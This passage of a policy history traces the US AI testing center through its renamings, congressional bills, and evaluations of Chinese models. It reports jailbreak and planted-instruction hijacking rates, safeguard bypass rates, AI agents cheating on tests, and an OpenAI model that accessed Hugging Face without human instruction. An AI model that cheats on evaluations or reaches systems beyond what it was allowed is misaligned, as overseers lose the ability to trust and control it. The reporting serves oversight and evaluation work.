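The House Science Committee accepted amendments from several Democrats that would widen the center's work. They cover standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI research conducted by AI itself. The last amendment partly revives the concern with "system autonomy" in Biden's memorandum. It would require the center to follow the trend, but not to test whether a model resists its operators. Foushee withdrew a proposal for child safety assessments.

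Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also supported the bill. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), she described the center as a "bipartisan initiative to measure risks of advanced AI systems". The committee's unanimous vote showed that both parties' members could agree on a testing office without "safety" in its name. As of early August, that vote was the bill's latest recorded action, according to the legislative tracking site Modern Action.

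#### A larger bargain over state laws

Obernolte was also pursuing a broader deal. On June 4, he and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Roll Call reported that the draft would codify CAISI, set safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. The draft resembles the bargain Lehane proposed in 2025, and it ties the center's future to the much more contentious question of whether federal law should override state AI laws.

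The two representatives later introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Cantwell released her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. By then, both parties were discussing obligations for developers that went well beyond CAISI's voluntary agreements.

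#### Budd's defense of the center

The day after the House committee's vote, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let the center continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible".

Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose its new role, but he wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that public findings helped American researchers and companies, citing CAISI's published reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lutnick had added work on adversaries' AI to the center's mandate, and that work gave Budd, a Republican, a reason to defend the center against a Republican White House.

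Obernolte's draft would give Budd only part of what he wanted. The director could publish an evaluation but would not have to.

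## What the center did afterward

The center kept testing models after Lutnick renamed it, which is why Budd could cite published research on DeepSeek. CAISI's DeepSeek report of September 30, 2025, took up one of the duties the Commerce Department had added in June, assessing adversaries' AI systems.

### Testing under the new name

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers. It found that they trailed the American models in performance and cost-effectiveness.

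CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. AISI's staff could have run these security tests under the old mandate, but they would have been less likely to measure how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones.

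According to NIST's list of the center's publications, CAISI assessed four more Chinese models in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it was released in June. Overall, it was about as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of an Anthropic model from four months earlier.

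One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored about 21 percent, compared with 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused during ten tasks that required it to build an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. CAISI warned that its tests understated how easy the model is to misuse, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its tendency to refuse.

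On September 17, CAISI published an assessment that judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai, also reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

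Work on chemical weapons, another of the three examples in the June 2025 mandate, took longer to produce a public result. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models usually answered a question even when they identified that it might be dangerous. Scale's research lead had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

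DualChem is good evidence of continuity. Scale built it under a February 2025 agreement with AISI, signed four months before the renaming. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. The agreement lasted through two name changes and several changes of director.

The center also kept writing guidance on how to test AI systems. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft advice for making evaluations valid and reproducible. Later publications covered the statistics of evaluations and the monitoring of AI systems. On the technical side, Whitford and FedScoop were largely right in their early judgment that the office would do much the same work as before.

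### Chinese models in public, American models in private

The center's public reporting did change. In December 2024, AISI and the UK institute published results from their joint pre-release testing of OpenAI's o1. Since the renaming, NIST lists five assessments of Chinese developers' models and none devoted to an American model. American models appear in those five mainly for comparison.

CAISI still tested American models. For the GLM-5.2 report, it measured the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with some safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the companies had probably given CAISI special access. CAISI also tested the safeguards on the public versions of several American models. Mowshowitz had wanted the government to examine American models after release, and CAISI did so, at least in part.

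Outsiders can learn a good deal from CAISI about the weaknesses of Chinese models but very little about those of the American models that most Americans use. The June 2025 mandate did not forbid publishing results on American systems, but developers may share a model more readily if they expect the findings to stay private, which gives the center a practical reason not to publish them.

### Loss of control

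Lovely worried that the center would stop studying loss of control, because the June 2025 list of risks left it out. But in its AI Action Plan, published seven weeks after the renaming, the White House told the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on understanding how models reach their answers and on methods for controlling them.

The plan also called for the government to prepare for AI failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes its instruction that planners limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail". The plan assigned NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry on standards for responding to such incidents. This brought accidents back into the center's work within two months, although its mandate did not name them.

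CAISI's staff also studied cheating by AI agents, the subject of a research blog post featured on the center's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An agent cheats on a test when it earns the score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by finding the answer online. The immediate problem is a misleading score. An agent that takes forbidden shortcuts is also failing to do what people asked, which is part of what worries researchers about loss of control.

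In July 2026, the center and its British counterpart tested a related ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged step 28.5. The network had no active defenders, so success does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

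This test measured what a model can do without help when ordered to attack. It did not measure whether a model would attack without orders, which became a practical question that same month. An OpenAI model under test accessed the AI company Hugging Face without human instruction, and no one identified it as responsible for several days, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its own models had inadvertently entered other organizations' systems.

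By early December, the center had published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The guidance covers the period before a developer releases a model, which is when the OpenAI incident happened. This goes a step beyond the center's mandate, which refers to "commercial" systems.

Lovely's prediction was half right. Work related to loss of control continued and grew after the incidents of 2026, but the center does not appear to have published an evaluation of whether a particular model resists its operators or avoids shutdown.

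### How testing regained the White House's attention

Carvão and his co-authors expected policy to favor speed and competition over long-term risk. For most of the following year, the administration used language that fit this expectation, although in its AI Action Plan it also told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks.

The change came in spring 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had shared with only about 50 companies because it could find and exploit software flaws so well. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in 2024. Officials were also discussing a formal review of new models. Platformer, whose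 writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described this as the return of a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked.

Mythos's hacking ability brought about this reversal, and the center's name had little to do with it. Officials who had no patience for "safety" could treat the model as a national security issue, and CAISI already had the staff and instructions to test for that. The 2025 change in vocabulary may have helped the center in this respect, since it could take on the new work without another change to its mandate.

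Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to review frontier models before release. Companies could give officials access up to 30 days in advance, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order left CAISI's role uncertain. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

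On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. It restored access after negotiations. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at about the same time, after talks with officials. The order to Anthropic came a year after Lutnick, who heads the department, promised not to regulate AI models, and it relied on a power that the center has never had.

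In August, five Democratic senators objected to how the government was making these decisions. They wrote that it had been too passive about the Hugging Face incident and had overstepped in Anthropic's case, CyberScoop reported. They also feared that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) adds that basic questions remained about how the June order would work. The letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) has six addressees, including three Cabinet secretaries, which gives some idea of how many people shared responsibility for AI by then.

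Banks, a Republican, sent his own letter about unreleased models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI had once asked for a single "front door" to the government, but by the summer of 2026 even senators had to choose among several offices to contact, and CAISI was not the obvious choice.

In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration had not said how it would monitor their compliance, according to a November Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government was intervening much more than in June 2025, but it did so case by case and wrote few public rules.

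### Money, leadership and publishing

The center took on this work with almost no additional money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer estimated that the UK institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The renaming did not cause this gap. AISI had started with the same $10 million, and the extra resources that Carson wanted had not arrived.

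The center's leadership was less stable than its budget. In April 2026, Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the director's job after four days. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic representative Ro Khanna noted a widespread belief that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic was the reason (Khanna 2026). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director has since also served as the center's acting head.

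The administration also seemed to want the center to be less visible. In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Transformer reported. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials, and that CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies.

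The halt was shorter and narrower than it first appeared. CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2 on July 17, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later. In August, Khanna complained more specifically that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report supports him, since it covers abilities, security and safeguards but has no section on political content. The omission was a retreat from Trump's AI Action Plan, which had asked CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions.

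The GLM-5.3 assessment appeared in September, so when the Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, that was no longer true in general. The incident guidance is now public too, and the center is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its user. The center has therefore resumed publishing on Chinese models and testing methods, but it has not resumed reports devoted to American models.

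In the same Associated Press story, two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

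Others told ABC News that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, because the center had struggled to get either and the White House had shown in June that it could give the center's work to someone else. But the evidence so far favors the critics, since White House officials had already interfered with the center's publications and no budget increase had followed. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the center.

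These events did not result from the June 2025 renaming. The center kept publishing for a year under its second name, and the restrictions came only after Mythos had made frontier models a concern for the president's security advisers. The office's older weakness, dating from 2023, was that no law protected it.

### The second renaming

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He later announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST staff last modified the agency's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. The center's abbreviation changed from CAISI to CAISSI.

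The center's instructions changed very little with the new name. NIST's page lists the same six duties as the June 2025 statement, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still does not include loss of control among the demonstrable risks, although reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control had led to the September safety pact.

Unlike Lutnick's renaming, this one began outside the Commerce Department and applied to the whole executive branch, so it is not evidence of what officials thought of the center in particular.

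The new term found some support in Washington. On November 2, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy program "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond argued in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that "artificial intelligence" was too broad because it covers everything from chess engines to spam filters. He used "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several respects. The government uses the term for AI in general, so its usage is as broad as the one Hammond criticized.
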